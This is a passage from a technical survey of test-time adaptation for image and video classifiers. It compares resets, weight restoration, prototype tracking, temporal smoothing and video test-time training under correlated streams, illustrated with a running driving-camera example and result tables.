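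This simulation supports the dependence on $\alpha$ and $B$, but it adds independent noise at each step and never varies $C$. The noise also has variance $\sigma^2/B$ by construction, so the simulation is a weak test of the predicted effect of batch size. It does not test whether recovery on real images takes 19 times as long when $C = 19$.

### From one shift to a whole drive

For a stream with $K$ shifts and $T$ steps, Zhou and colleagues limit the share of steps on which the model misses its target:

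$$\text{failure share} \le \delta+\frac{(K+1)\,\tau}{T}.$$

The bound counts the first $\tau$ steps after each shift as failures and allows a failure rate of $\delta$ on the rest. The extra 1 covers the start of the stream. With $\delta = 0.05$, $K = 9$, $\tau = 100$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the limit is 0.15. With 99 shifts it is 1.05, which is uninformative because a failure rate cannot exceed 1.

The tunnel's 60-unit drop forces the resolution $\Delta_W$ up to 120, which leaves only one declared shift in the drive. With 2,531 batches of 64 and a recovery time of 100 batches, the failure share is at most 0.13. But the target $\epsilon$ has to exceed $\Delta_W$ times a constant that reflects how strongly the images affect the loss. If one unit of brightness can change the loss by 0.01, the target has to exceed 1.2. Guessing among four classes has a loss of 1.39, so a model could meet this target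 and do little better than guessing.

Describing the tunnel frame by frame lowers $\Delta_W$ to 4 and the smallest possible target to about 0.04, but it also raises the limit on the number of shifts to 100. If recovery still takes 6,400 frames, the bound on the failure share is about 4, which is again uninformative because a share cannot exceed 1. With an abrupt change, we must therefore accept either a weak target or no guarantee.

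Several assumptions also exclude the failures that matter most in video. The theory omits the biased gradients that class bursts cause, and it assumes that the weights stay near the source model's, which rules out most forms of collapse. Zhou and colleagues prove recovery only when conditions stay fixed after a shift. When conditions keep changing, as at dusk, the theorem assumes recovery on each segment.

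### Pulling the weights back towards the source

The assumption that weights stay near the source model's does not hold automatically. *ReservoirTTA* (Vray, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) shows that with a fixed learning rate and independent gradient noise, the variance of the weights grows in proportion to the number of updates. Over the 560 updates of the motorway stretch, random noise would carry the weights about 24 typical steps from their starting point, while a constant bias would carry them 560 steps.

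One remedy mixes a little of the source weights $\theta_0$ into the model after each update:

$$\theta_t=\kappa\left(\theta_{t-1}-\eta g_t\right)+(1-\kappa)\,\theta_0.$$

With $\kappa = 0.99$, the variance never exceeds that of about 49 unrestrained updates, and the effect of each update halves every 69 updates, or two and a half minutes of the drive. The pull also limits bias. In the earlier two-class example, the drift $b$ towards "car" on the motorway levels off at about 0.21 instead of reaching 1.2, so the model still labels lorries correctly.

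The pull also limits useful changes. If rain requires a large, lasting change to the weights, the model can make only part of it.

CoTTA, the 2022 method behind the standard blocks of corruptions, restores a random selection of weights to their source values after each update. If each weight has a 1% chance of restoration, this has the same average effect as the formula above with $\kappa = 0.99$, but adds some noise. CoTTA also trains on predictions averaged over several altered copies of each image, so its results don't isolate the effect of restoration.

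### Resets on a schedule

A full reset discards every update and needs no labels or training data, only a stored copy of the weights. But Maharana and colleagues define continual test-time adaptation as having no resets. Press and colleagues challenged such methods with RDumb, which runs the entropy-minimizing method ETA and returns to the source weights every 1,000 steps.

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) compares scheduled resets with its own method, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), which resets only when collapse seems likely. The comparison used a ResNet-50 on CCC, the streams in which one corruption gradually replaces another. ROID mixes in source weights after each update. The table gives average accuracy.

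| Method | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| CoTTA | 17.5% | 9.8% | 1.5% |
| ETA, no resets | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| ETA, reset every 1,000 steps | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ETA with ASR | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |
| ROID, no resets | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID, reset every 1,000 steps | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

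Scheduled resets more than double ETA's accuracy at medium difficulty. They do almost nothing for ROID except on the hard streams, presumably because its constant pull toward the source weights already prevents most of the damage. Despite its partial restoration, CoTTA's accuracy falls well below the frozen model's on the easy and medium streams.

Resets can lower accuracy when they come at the wrong time. Lim and colleagues compared accuracy on the ten batches before each of RDumb's resets on the hard streams with accuracy on the ten batches after it. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by 11.6 points on average, while the others raised it by an average of 4.3. Overall, a reset immediately lowered accuracy by about 2 points on average, but ETA collapsed without any resets. After a harmful reset, the model needed 214 batches on average to regain its previous best accuracy. On the drive,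 1,000 steps take 36 minutes, so 214 batches take more than seven minutes.

Resetting on a fixed schedule may also work better on a benchmark than in real driving, where conditions change at irregular intervals. On Lim and colleagues' hard streams, scheduled resets raised ROID's accuracy from 9.6% to 14.0% when corruptions had regular durations, but lowered it from 16.5% to 16.0% when the durations varied at random, with the same random seed. However, ROID without resets was much more accurate on the irregular stream, so resets had less damage to undo.

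The effect of resets also depends on the network. In *BayesTTA*, Cui, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran Tent on CIFAR-10 images whose lighting changes in seven steps from dark to overexposed. They used CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing its features with those of the class names. With a ResNet-50 as the image network, resets raised accuracy from 10.7%, about the same as guessing among ten classes, to 63.5%. With a vision transformer, resets lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 87.5%, because there was no collapse to prevent.

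### Resets on detection

ASR decides when to reset from how concentrated the model's predictions are. It averages the class scores over a batch, converts the averages into probabilities $\hat p_k$ and computes

$$c_t=\sum_k \hat p_k\log\hat p_k,$$

which is the entropy with its sign reversed. A high $c_t$ means that a few classes dominate. ASR resets when $c_t$ rises above its own running average. After a reset, the running average restarts at a deliberately high value, which gives the model time to adapt before another reset can occur.

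ASR resets more layers the further $c_t$ is above the average. It starts with the layers nearest the output because training on wrong labels tends to corrupt those first. It also keeps an average of the weights from before earlier resets and pulls the most important weights back towards that average.

The timing of resets and the number of layers reset both contributed to the result. On one set of the hard streams, ROID with full ASR reached 21.4% accuracy. Resetting every 20,000 steps instead of using the detector lowered accuracy to 17.2%, and resetting every layer lowered it to 16.0%. ASR took 32 batches to recover from harmful resets, while RDumb took 214.

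Lim and colleagues chose ASR's settings on a small part of the hard streams, which may inflate its results there. Its advantage over scheduled resets was also smaller with a vision transformer. On the hard streams, ETA reached 24.5% with ASR and 23.3% with scheduled resets, while ROID reached 28.1% with ASR and 25.7% with scheduled resets.

*RDumb++* (2026) reports a different result on how much to reset. It adds two detectors to RDumb, one based on the entropy of the predictions and one on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With either detector, full resets beat the fixed schedule on the medium CCC streams and also beat milder "soft" resets. The two papers define partial resets differently, so their results don't settle whether keeping some of the adapted weights is generally better. In both papers, resetting when a change is detected can work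 better than resetting on a fixed schedule.

### When a class burst triggers a reset

None of the CCC streams contains class bursts, and ASR's signal does not distinguish a burst from a collapse. For the four-class road camera, the average predictions in town might be (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), which gives $c_t = -1.28$. On the motorway they might be (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), which gives $c_t = -0.17$. The value for the first motorway batch would therefore exceed the running average and trigger a reset, even if the model had classified every frame correctly.

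Lim and colleagues reply that if the imbalance lasts, the running average rises to match it, so the motorway should not keep triggering resets. They also argue that a reset during a burst is desirable, because one-sided batches produce biased updates. To test this, they used a separate class-balanced batch to tell real collapses from false alarms, and found that accuracy improved when they lowered the threshold to allow more false resets.

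The argument has some merit. In the two-class example, a reset halfway along the motorway would return $b$ to zero, but it would also discard what the model had learned about the rain, even though it was still raining. Pausing the updates, as the diversity-aware buffer does during a run of similar predictions, avoids the bias without discarding that knowledge.

The experiments don't show how ASR would behave on such a camera. The main test with class bursts used 1,000 classes and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, which made the bursts too mild to challenge either method. ROID with ASR reached 49.1% with bursts and 49.5% in random order, and even ETA, which has no protection against bursts, had 43.6% in both orders. Lim and colleagues found that ASR also remained effective under stronger imbalance, but a four-class stream can fill hundreds of consecutive batches with one class.

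Raising the threshold would prevent some false resets but can lower accuracy. On a stream of recurring corruptions, Lim and colleagues delayed each reset until $c_t$ exceeded its average by 0.01. ROID's average accuracy with ASR fell from 41.6% to 38.1%, and ETA's fell from 36.9% to 28.3%, which is worse than ETA without resets (35.9%). They attribute the loss to corrupted weights entering the average that ASR later uses to restore knowledge.

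Evidence that doesn't depend on the current traffic is a better safeguard. For instance, OriTTA's collapse check classifies a stored set of images with one example per class. An engineer can also run the frozen model on the frames that triggered the alarm. If the frozen model also labels nearly all of them as cars, a burst of cars is likely, unless conditions are so bad that it makes the same mistake.

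### Keeping adaptations for conditions that return

Resets are especially wasteful when conditions recur. The tunnel lasts 28 batches, so a model that needs 100 batches to recover never fully adapts to it, and then has to unlearn in daylight whatever it learned. If the system stores the tunnel weights and resumes from them in each tunnel, it can train on 280 batches over ten tunnels.

*ReservoirTTA* keeps a separate set of weights for each condition. It describes each batch by the variances of features in the early layers of a separate, frozen network, which mostly reflect texture and colour. If this description is not close enough to that of any earlier condition, it starts a new set of weights, copied from the stored set that gives the most confident and varied predictions on the batch. It then updates only the set that matches the current condition, and predicts with a weighted average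 of all the sets. An earlier method, *Test-time Adaptation in the Dynamic World with Compound Domain Knowledge Management* (2022), also keeps one module per condition and gives driving through tunnels as an example of a sudden shift.

Storing weights for each condition takes little memory because only the adaptable ones need copying. In the ResNet-50 that Lim and colleagues used, these are about 53,000 of the 25.5 million weights, or roughly 0.2 megabytes per condition. Matching is the weak point because the variances come from one batch. The method could mistake 64 near-copies of a white lorry for a new condition and give them their own weights.

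Lim and colleagues tested several methods on four severe ImageNet-C corruptions, repeated 20 times. The table also includes PeTTA (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023, *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*), which monitors how close the model is to collapse and adjusts its updates accordingly.

| Method | Accuracy, first visit | Accuracy, 20th visit |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 3.1% | 3.1% |
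| PeTTA | 11.9% | 12.4% |
| CoTTA | 18.8% | 37.2% |
| ETA | 30.6% | 35.8% |
| ROID | 35.3% | 38.0% |
| ROID, reset every 1,000 steps | 35.6% | 35.8% |
| ROID with ReservoirTTA | 31.5% | 37.1% |
| ROID with ASR | 35.7% | 43.0% |

As expected, scheduled resets prevented almost all improvement between visits. PeTTA was stable but adapted little. ReservoirTTA did slightly worse than ROID alone, which is surprising because this stream should suit it. Vray and colleagues report that ReservoirTTA beats CoTTA, RDumb and PeTTA on recurring conditions, so its benefit may depend on the underlying method and on how different the conditions are. If the four corruptions need similar corrections, separate weights only divide the training data among them. Day and tunnel lighting might differ more, but this experiment does not include them.

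CoTTA's large improvement suggests that a single model can also benefit from repetition. However, some of the improvement may come from longer adaptation to severe corruption, since the test has no control stream of the same length without repeats.

### Following gradual change

Light fades gradually at dusk, so there is no clear moment to reset the model or switch between stored weights. *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick, 2024) presents STAD, a method that tracks the drift instead. STAD leaves most of the network frozen and replaces the final layer with one prototype per class, which is a typical feature vector. It assumes that each prototype moves a little at every step and that the feature vectors of that class's images scatter around it.

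In the simplest version, each prototype follows a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a moving quantity from noisy measurements. For one feature, let $P$ be the variance of the previous estimate, $q$ the variance of the drift per step and $s^2$ the variance of a single image. When $m$ images of the class arrive, the prototype moves towards their average by the fraction

$$\frac{P+q}{P+q+s^2/m}.$$

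Faster drift increases the fraction and noisier images reduce it, so the filter adjusts its averaging window automatically. If no lorry appears, the lorry prototype doesn't move. This protects it during a run of cars, but because the prototypes drift independently, the model learns nothing about wet lorries from seeing cars in the rain.

Repeated frames would distort the filter's update. With $P + q = 0.05$ and $s^2 = 1$, images of 64 independent cars move the prototype 76% of the way to their average. If 64 frames of one car carry only as much information as 4 independent images, the prototype should move only 17% of the way. STAD assumes that images are independent given their classes and prototypes, so it would move the prototype much too far towards the one car in view.

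Schirmer and colleagues tested STAD on three datasets whose images change over years: school portraits (Yearbook), product and vehicle photographs (EVIS) and satellite images of land use (FMoW). They presented each period's images either shuffled or sorted by class. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Yearbook, shuffled | Yearbook, by class | EVIS, shuffled | EVIS, by class | FMoW, shuffled | FMoW, by class |
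|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 81.3% | 81.3% | 56.6% | 56.6% | 68.9% | 68.9% |
| Tent | 84.5% | 70.5% | 45.7% | 14.5% | 67.9% | 10.2% |
| CoTTA | 84.4% | 66.1% | 46.1% | 14.7% | 68.5% | 10.2% |
| STAD | 85.5% | 84.5% | 56.7% | 62.1% | 68.9% | 86.3% |

Tent and CoTTA failed when images were sorted by class, and restoring source weights did not prevent CoTTA's failure. STAD never did clearly worse than the frozen model, but on shuffled EVIS and FMoW images it gained almost nothing by tracking the drift. Its 17-point gain on FMoW appears only when images are sorted by class, so the gain comes from the order of the images rather than from tracking change over the years.

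To test the drift model, Schirmer and colleagues removed it and computed the prototypes from each batch alone. Accuracy on Yearbook fell from 85.5% to 61.0%. Memory of earlier batches therefore matters, although T3A, a simpler prototype method without a drift model, reached 83.5%.

STAD is less suited to changes that degrade the image, such as bad weather. When CIFAR-10 images were gradually corrupted more severely, STAD raised accuracy from 73.5% to 77.0%, while Tent reached 87.6% and CoTTA 88.2%. Noise and blur alter the network's early features, and adjusting the final layer cannot fully correct for that. For a camera operating at dusk, an engineer might therefore have to choose between STAD, which tolerates bursts of a single class, and a method like Tent or CoTTA, which improves accuracy more but needs protection from those bursts.

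*BayesTTA* combines the two kinds of correction for CLIP. It keeps running estimates of the mean and spread of each class's features, without storing images, and uses them to adjust CLIP's predictions. It then trains the normalization layers on the adjusted predictions and averages the resulting weights over time. Cui and colleagues assume images are independent draws from the current distribution, so their tests do not include class bursts or repeated frames.

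On the images with changing light, *BayesTTA* raised the accuracy of CLIP with a ResNet-50 from 60.4% to 81.6%, while CoTTA lowered it to 14.8%. Most of *BayesTTA*'s gain was unrelated to the light. Accuracy rose from 68.8% to 85.6% even on unaltered images at normal brightness, because CLIP had never trained specifically on these ten classes. Adapting to the light added a further benefit at the extremes of brightness. On the most overexposed images, the gain was 29.5 points, about 13 more than at normal brightness.

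## Using correlation as information

STAD gained 17 points on satellite images that arrived sorted by class, but gained nothing when the same images arrived shuffled. Correlation can therefore raise accuracy as well as lower it, depending on what the system estimates.

If a feature's correlation at lag $k$ is $0.9^k$, a batch of 64 frames estimates its long-run average only about as precisely as 4 independent frames would. But the latest value helps predict the next one, which it would not do if the frames were independent. A forecast based on the latest value has an error variance of $1-0.9^2 = 0.19$ times the feature's variance, a reduction of 81%.

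*Conditional Risk Minimization for Stochastic Processes* (2015) distinguishes marginal risk, the expected loss on the next observation without regard to what came before, from conditional risk, the expected loss given the recent history. The best predictor for conditional risk changes with the history, so the system has to recompute it at every step. On the motorway, for example, the best predictor predicts another car, whereas in town it has to account for pedestrians.

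### Carrying a label from frame to frame

The simplest way to use temporal correlation is to average the model's predictions over the last few frames, but the gain can be small. In *Test-Time Training on Video Streams*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) smoothed the output of a frozen network that labels every pixel of driving videos. This raised the network's score by 0.4 points, even though they chose the window length that worked best on those videos.

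Smoothing can also prolong an error. Suppose the model normally assigns the car ahead a 60% probability of being a car and 40% of being a lorry, but glare raises the lorry probability to 99% for ten frames. An average over the last 31 frames, about one second, favours "lorry" from the sixth glare frame until only five glare frames remain in the window, so ten wrong frames become thirty. A majority vote over the same window would stay correct, because it takes 16 frames to change. But it would also take 16 frames to register a pedestrian stepping into the road, and a car at 108 km/h travels 16 metres in that time.

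A hidden Markov model replaces the fixed window with probabilities that one class follows another. Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues (2026), in *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation*, use one in their method, OATTA, which changes only the model's output. Let $A$ be the table of transition probabilities, $p_{t-1}$ the class probabilities after the previous frame and $q_t$ the model's prediction for the current frame alone. OATTA first forecasts the class from the past and then combines the forecast with the new prediction:

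$$\pi_t = A^{\top}p_{t-1}, \qquad p_t(k) = \frac{q_t(k)\,\pi_t(k)}{\sum_j q_t(j)\,\pi_t(j)}.$$

If the classes "car" and "lorry" each persist from one frame to the next with probability 0.95, and the previous estimate was 95% "car", the forecast is 90.5% "car". If dirt on the lens then makes the model give "lorry" 55%, the combined estimate is still 89% "car". If a real lorry appears instead and the model gives "lorry" 80% on every frame, the estimate switches to "lorry" on the second frame. With a persistence of 0.999, which is more typical of video, and a starting estimate of 99.9% "car", it switches on the fifth.

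OATTA learns $A$ during deployment by counting which predictions follow which, giving less weight to uncertain ones. It counts the model's raw predictions rather than the combined estimates, so its corrections can't reinforce themselves. An optional gate moves the result back towards $q_t$ if $\pi_t$ has not recently predicted the model's output better than class frequencies alone.

Across 15 combinations of network and dataset, covering images, sensor readings and text, OATTA raised the frozen models' accuracy by 1.5 points on average. For a vision transformer on photographs from wildlife cameras, accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.1%. Tent alone raised accuracy by 0.45 points on average, and adding OATTA increased that gain to 1.01 points, so the temporal forecast still helped after the weights had adapted.

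The formula assumes that images are independent once their classes are known, and repeated frames violate this assumption. Suppose the model rates a dirty lorry as 60% likely to be a car in every frame. The filter treats each repeat of this error as new evidence, so with a persistence of 0.95 its estimate climbs to 91% "car". A higher persistence would push the estimate higher. Running the filter on every tenth frame would reduce the double counting, but it would also respond more slowly.

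Some methods use less of the order. ROID, whose pull towards the source weights came up with resets, also corrects predictions for the class mix of the current batch. As *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) describes, it averages the batch's predictions into $\hat p_t$ and smooths the result over the $N_c$ classes:

$$\bar p_t = \frac{\hat p_t+\gamma}{1+\gamma N_c}.$$

On the motorway, $\hat p_t$ might be 0.94 for cars and 0.02 for each of the other three classes. With $\gamma = 0.25$, the smoothed values are about 0.6 for cars and 0.135 for each of the others. Multiplying a prediction of 50% "pedestrian" and 40% "car" by these values and renormalising would raise "car" to 75%. This correction is usually right on a motorway, but it would mislabel a driver standing beside a broken-down vehicle as a car.

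Du and colleagues average the features of each image with those of the previous one, which amounts to averaging the two sets of class scores. This markedly reduced accuracy on independent images, so they use the average only when it gives a more confident prediction than the single image. The safeguard can fail when a new object enters. Suppose the previous frame's score was +4 for "car" over "lorry", and the new frame shows a lorry and scores −1. The average is +1.5, which gives 82% "car", while the new frame alone gives 73% "lorry", so the rule wrongly picks "car".

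### Letting similar images share a label

LAME (Laplacian Adjusted Maximum-likelihood Estimation) uses the similarity between images, whereas OATTA uses their order. Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues designed LAME to avoid the risks of updating weights (*Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, 2022). It keeps the network frozen and revises the network's predictions one batch at a time.

Let $q_i$ be the network's class probabilities for image $i$ and $z_i$ the revised ones. Let $w_{ij}$ measure how similar the features of images $i$ and $j$ are. LAME minimizes

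$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(z_i\,\|\,q_i)-\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,z_i\cdot z_j.$$

The first term keeps each revised prediction close to the original. The second rewards similar images for having the same label. To find a minimum, LAME starts from the original predictions and repeats the update

$$z_{ik}\leftarrow\frac{q_{ik}\exp\left(\sum_j w_{ij}z_{jk}\right)}{\sum_{k'}q_{ik'}\exp\left(\sum_j w_{ij}z_{jk'}\right)}$$

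until the values settle. Suppose one frame is 45% "car" and 55% "lorry", and it resembles four frames that are each 90% "car", with a similarity of 0.5. The four neighbours multiply the odds of "car" by $e^{1.6}$, or about 5, and the frame becomes 80% "car" after one update.

Gong and colleagues included LAME when they compared random order with class bursts. The table gives the errors. The ImageNet-C images in the "bursts" column were sorted by class.

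| Dataset | Frozen model | LAME, bursts | LAME, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 42.3% | 36.2% | 44.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 66.6% | 63.3% | 68.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 86.1% | 82.7% | 86.3% |

During a burst, the images most similar to a given one usually belong to its class, so agreement among them corrects mistakes. A random batch of 64 from ten classes has only about six images of each, and corruption makes the classes harder to tell apart. More of an image's neighbours then belong to other classes and shift its label toward the wrong class. LAME doesn't use the order of images within a batch, so correlation helps it only by changing which images are batched together.

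LAME's gains in Boudiaf and colleagues' own tests were largest on artificial streams. Across three tests with correlated data, it raised accuracy by 6.7 points on average. The gain was 15 points on ImageNet-V2, a set of photographs presented class by class, but averaged only roughly 2.5 points on the other two tests, which used real video. On Gong and colleagues' driving footage with rendered rain, LAME reduced the error from 12.3% to 11.3%, a difference well within the variation between runs. When the data came in random order, LAME lowered accuracy by at most about half a point in Boudiaf and colleagues' tests.

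LAME's main advantage is that it rarely lowers accuracy by much. With one fixed setting per method, chosen on separate validation streams, a vision transformer averaged 71.2% accuracy over seven tests with LAME, 67.7% when frozen and 54.0% with Tent. LAME also ran about twice as fast as Tent. But it can't repair the network's features, and its error on the CIFAR-10-C bursts was about 15 points higher than NOTE's. If fog causes the model to misclassify most cars as lorries, making predictions agree spreads the error to the cars it had classified correctly.

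### Training on the last 1.6 seconds

Wang and colleagues go further and use correlated frames to update the weights. Their network has a shared encoder, which turns an image into features, and two branches that use those features. One branch segments the image, outlining objects and regions. The other reconstructs the missing parts of an image with 80% of its patches blacked out. Before deployment, the researchers train all three parts together on labelled still images.

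During the video, the segmentation branch stays fixed. For each new frame, the method draws a batch from the last $k$ frames, hides parts of them and takes one gradient step on the encoder $f$ and the reconstruction branch $g$ to reduce

$$\frac1k\sum_{t'=t-k+1}^{t}\ell_s\big(g(f(\tilde x_{t'})),\,x_{t'}\big),$$

where $\tilde x$ is the masked frame and $\ell_s$ the squared error of the reconstruction. It then segments the current frame and carries the new weights over to the next. They used $k = 16$, which is 1.6 seconds at 10 frames a second.

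A run of cars is less dangerous here than it is for Tent, because answering "car" to everything doesn't help to reconstruct an image.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on KITTI-STEP, a set of urban driving videos up to 106 seconds long, and on COCO Videos, three five-minute recordings from a walking person's point of view. They chose all settings using the KITTI-STEP validation videos. In the table, the COCO columns give average precision for outlining individual objects and panoptic quality for labelling objects and background together. The KITTI columns give the average overlap between predicted and true regions. Higher is better in every column.

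| Method | COCO, objects | COCO, panoptic | KITTI, validation | KITTI, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 16.7 | 13.9 | 53.8 | 52.5 |
| Tent | 16.6 | 14.6 | 53.8 | 52.2 |
| Current frame only, reset each time | 35.4 | 20.1 | 53.6 | 52.5 |
| Window of 16 frames, reset each time | 35.7 | 20.2 | 53.6 | 52.5 |
| Current frame only, weights carried over | 36.1 | 20.7 | 54.3 | 54.4 |
| Window and carried weights | 37.6 | 21.7 | 55.4 | 54.3 |
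| All frames of the video, shuffled | 33.6 | 19.6 | 53.2 | 51.2 |

On COCO Videos, the full method more than doubled the frozen model's score for objects, but most of the 20.9-point gain did not depend on correlation. Training on the current frame alone, with a reset after every frame, gained 18.7 points, and using earlier frames added the other 2.2. On KITTI-STEP, training on single frames gained nothing, so the whole improvement of just under two points came from earlier frames. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the KITTI-STEP validation frames, the method did worse than the frozen model.

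Training on the entire video did worse than training on the last 1.6 seconds, even though it had access to future frames and Wang and colleagues stopped it at the step with the best true score. When they varied the window length $k$, results improved as it grew from one frame and declined when it became too long. The best window was somewhat longer on COCO Videos than on KITTI-STEP. They give the example of a person who walks into a lecture hall. A frame from one second ago shows the same hall, but a frame from twenty seconds ago shows the place outside.

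Their theorem expresses this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose consecutive frames differ by at most $\eta$, a change in the image alters the gradient by at most $\beta$ times its size, and the reconstruction gradient equals the true gradient plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The expected excess loss is then at most

$$\frac{1}{2\alpha}\left(k^2\beta^2\eta^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\right),$$

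where $\alpha$ describes the curvature of the loss. The first term is the bias from old frames and the second is the noise. The best window is proportional to $(\sigma^2/\beta^2\eta^2)^{1/3}$, the same cube root as in the earlier calculation for a drifting average. The noise term $\sigma^2/k$ needs the noise in different frames to be uncorrelated, which is doubtful for near-copies.

The method is far too slow for a live camera. It took 4.1 seconds per frame on a data-centre processor, compared with 1.8 seconds for the frozen network, and the videos ran at ten frames per second.

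### Why corrupted photographs favour a long memory

Earlier experiments on test-time training led to the opposite conclusion about how much data to use. They used independent photographs that all had the same artificial corruption, such as noise, and accuracy improved as the model trained on more images.

The theorem helps explain the difference. Bias grows with the window because older frames need different corrections. If every image has the same noise, the correction is largely the same for all of them, so old images add little bias and still reduce the variance, and the best memory is as long as possible. In an ordinary video without added corruption, much of what the model can learn is about the room or street in view, and it stops being useful when the camera moves on. Methods that adapt only the normalization layers fit this explanation, since they help on corrupted images but brought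 no improvement for object outlines on COCO Videos or on KITTI-STEP.

On the example drive, both kinds of learning matter at once. Rain affects the town and the motorway alike, so a correction for rain can draw on half an hour of frames, but the appearance of the lorry ahead matters only while it is in view. A model can avoid compromising on a single window by keeping separate memories, such as a balanced memory bank for the normalization statistics and a window of one or two seconds for the scene.

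### Videos that last for hours

Carrying weights from frame to frame causes problems over long videos. In *Forget, Anticipate and Adapt*, Modi, Noel and colleagues (2026) collected videos of city walking tours up to three hours long and found that Wang and colleagues' method degraded after about 50 minutes, which is shorter than the 90-minute example drive.

Their own method, the Frame Forgetting Network, trains only on frames that contain something new. It predicts the next frame and measures the pixel error $v$ of that prediction. It also computes the similarity $a$ between the current frame's features and those of the last frame on which it trained. The surprise is

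$$S=\log(1+v)\,(1-a).$$

With a pixel error of 0.5, the surprise is 0.004 when a shaking camera still shows the same street ($a = 0.99$) and 0.32 when the video cuts to another street ($a = 0.2$). The network trains when the surprise is more than one standard deviation above its recent average. In a car waiting at a red light, it would therefore stop training on nearly identical frames of the vehicle in front. When a frame leaves the window, the method also takes a step that moves the network's features for that frame back to what they were before it trained on it.

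| Method | COCO, objects | KITTI, test | City tours, objects | Seconds per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 16.7 | 52.5 | – | 1.8 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 37.6 | 54.3 | 31.4 | 4.1 |
| Frame Forgetting Network | 45.1 | 59.5 | 36.7 | 0.7 |

The network's performance stayed stable over three hours. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of frames, because the method also learns to predict the next frame and its training included at least one long video, whereas Wang and colleagues used only still images. Modi and colleagues also don't list a frozen model for the city tours, so those results show which adapting method did best but not how much adaptation helped. The method needs about 42 seconds at the start to fill its memory.

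Sacilotti, dos Santos and Almeida (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Dual Distillation for Videos Under Severe Distribution Shifts*, studied short clips of human actions. Their method, TADD, uses correlation within each clip by averaging the features a frozen CLIP model extracts from 16 frames. It then trains a small adapter on each batch of eight clips before classifying them. Training keeps the adapter's predictions close to those of CLIP and of a second, frozen adapter trained on the source videos.

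The order of the clips made a large difference. With a source adapter from the UCF101 action dataset and test clips from HMDB51, the frozen CLIP model classified 82.8% of clips correctly. TADD reached 83.2% with clips in random order and 90.5% when each batch contained only one action. This is probably because eight clips of the same action push the adapter in the same direction, and TADD classifies those clips right after the update. When the datasets were swapped, the gap was much smaller (91.6% in random order and 93.2% in one-action batches). The two frozen reference models presumably stop the adapter from drifting towards whichever action came last, but we can't tell from tests on separate clips whether that holds over hours of continuous video.

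Storing older frames can even lower a model's accuracy. *StreamTTT* (Chen, Zhong and Shou, 2026) presents a model that answers questions about a video while it plays. The model reads recent frames directly and stores older ones in weights that it updates as it goes. It scored 78.1% on questions about the current scene, while a frozen model that saw only the last four frames scored 78.7%. The memory helped on questions about earlier events, where the model scored 59.5% and the frozen one 51.3%. In another test, where the model could read the whole clip directly, adding the stored weights lowered accuracy from 66.8% to 60.8%. These tests measure recall, not adaptation to shift, but the results are consistent with the finding that short windows worked best for segmentation.

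### When to exploit correlation and when to remove it

The engineer should use recent frames in their natural order when the result applies to the present frame, such as the label or outline of the vehicle ahead. When the result must also apply to later scenes, the engineer should thin or balance the frames first. Such results include normalization statistics for the rain, lasting changes to the weights, alarm thresholds and the error bar on an accuracy figure. Wang and colleagues' weight updates are for the present frame because they help by fitting the current scene, and a system that uses them on a long drive needs some way to forget them.

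Using correlation also requires evidence that the past still predicts the present. A gate like OATTA's detects when the class order becomes random, but it reacts late to sudden changes because it averages over a window. At a scene cut, such as a security monitor switching cameras, the system should immediately clear its smoothing window and temporal forecast. A large jump in the frozen model's features can signal the cut. A new object in an unchanged scene is harder to detect because most of the image stays the same. If missing a pedestrian is much worse than braking unnecessarily, a confident "pedestrian" prediction from a single frame should bypass the smoothing.

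An engineer can use both approaches in one system, as long as the smoothed labels don't reach the memory bank or the weight updates. Otherwise, if smoothing relabelled a lone pedestrian as a car, the pedestrian would be stored in a place reserved for cars, and the model would train on the wrong label. Kim and colleagues follow the same principle by learning transitions from raw predictions. On the motorway in the rain, the normalization statistics would come from a balanced bank that changes over minutes. The temporal forecast would affect only the final output, so a wrong guess would disappear within a few frames without changing the weights.

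## Judging whether adaptation works

An average over a whole test can hide the conditions in which an adapting model fails. Suppose an engineer has labelled frames from many drives, half by day and half by night, and tests four options on them. The engineer runs each option on the frames from each condition twice, once in shuffled order and once in the order they were recorded. The numbers in this table are invented.

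| | Frozen source model | Frozen large model | Adapted statistics | Adapted weights with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, shuffled | 95% | 96% | 94% | 95% |
| Day, recorded order | 95% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| Night, shuffled | 72% | 82% | 84% | 88% |
| Night, recorded order | 72% | 82% | 81% | 78% |
| Worst minute, recorded order | 54% | 66% | 62% | 20% |
| Minutes below 70%, recorded order | 17% | 2% | 4% | 12% |

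On shuffled frames, adapting the weights gives the highest average accuracy, 91.5%, compared with 83.5% for the source model. When the frames are in recorded order, adapting the weights averages only 85%, and the frozen large model has the highest average, 89%. A fuller report would include more than two levels of correlation, such as those in the nine-stream grid.

The second column should hold a current large vision model. Much of the research starts from a ResNet-50 that classifies only 18% of severely corrupted ImageNet images correctly, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. Adaptation also takes computing time, and the engineer could use it on a larger model that needs no adaptation.

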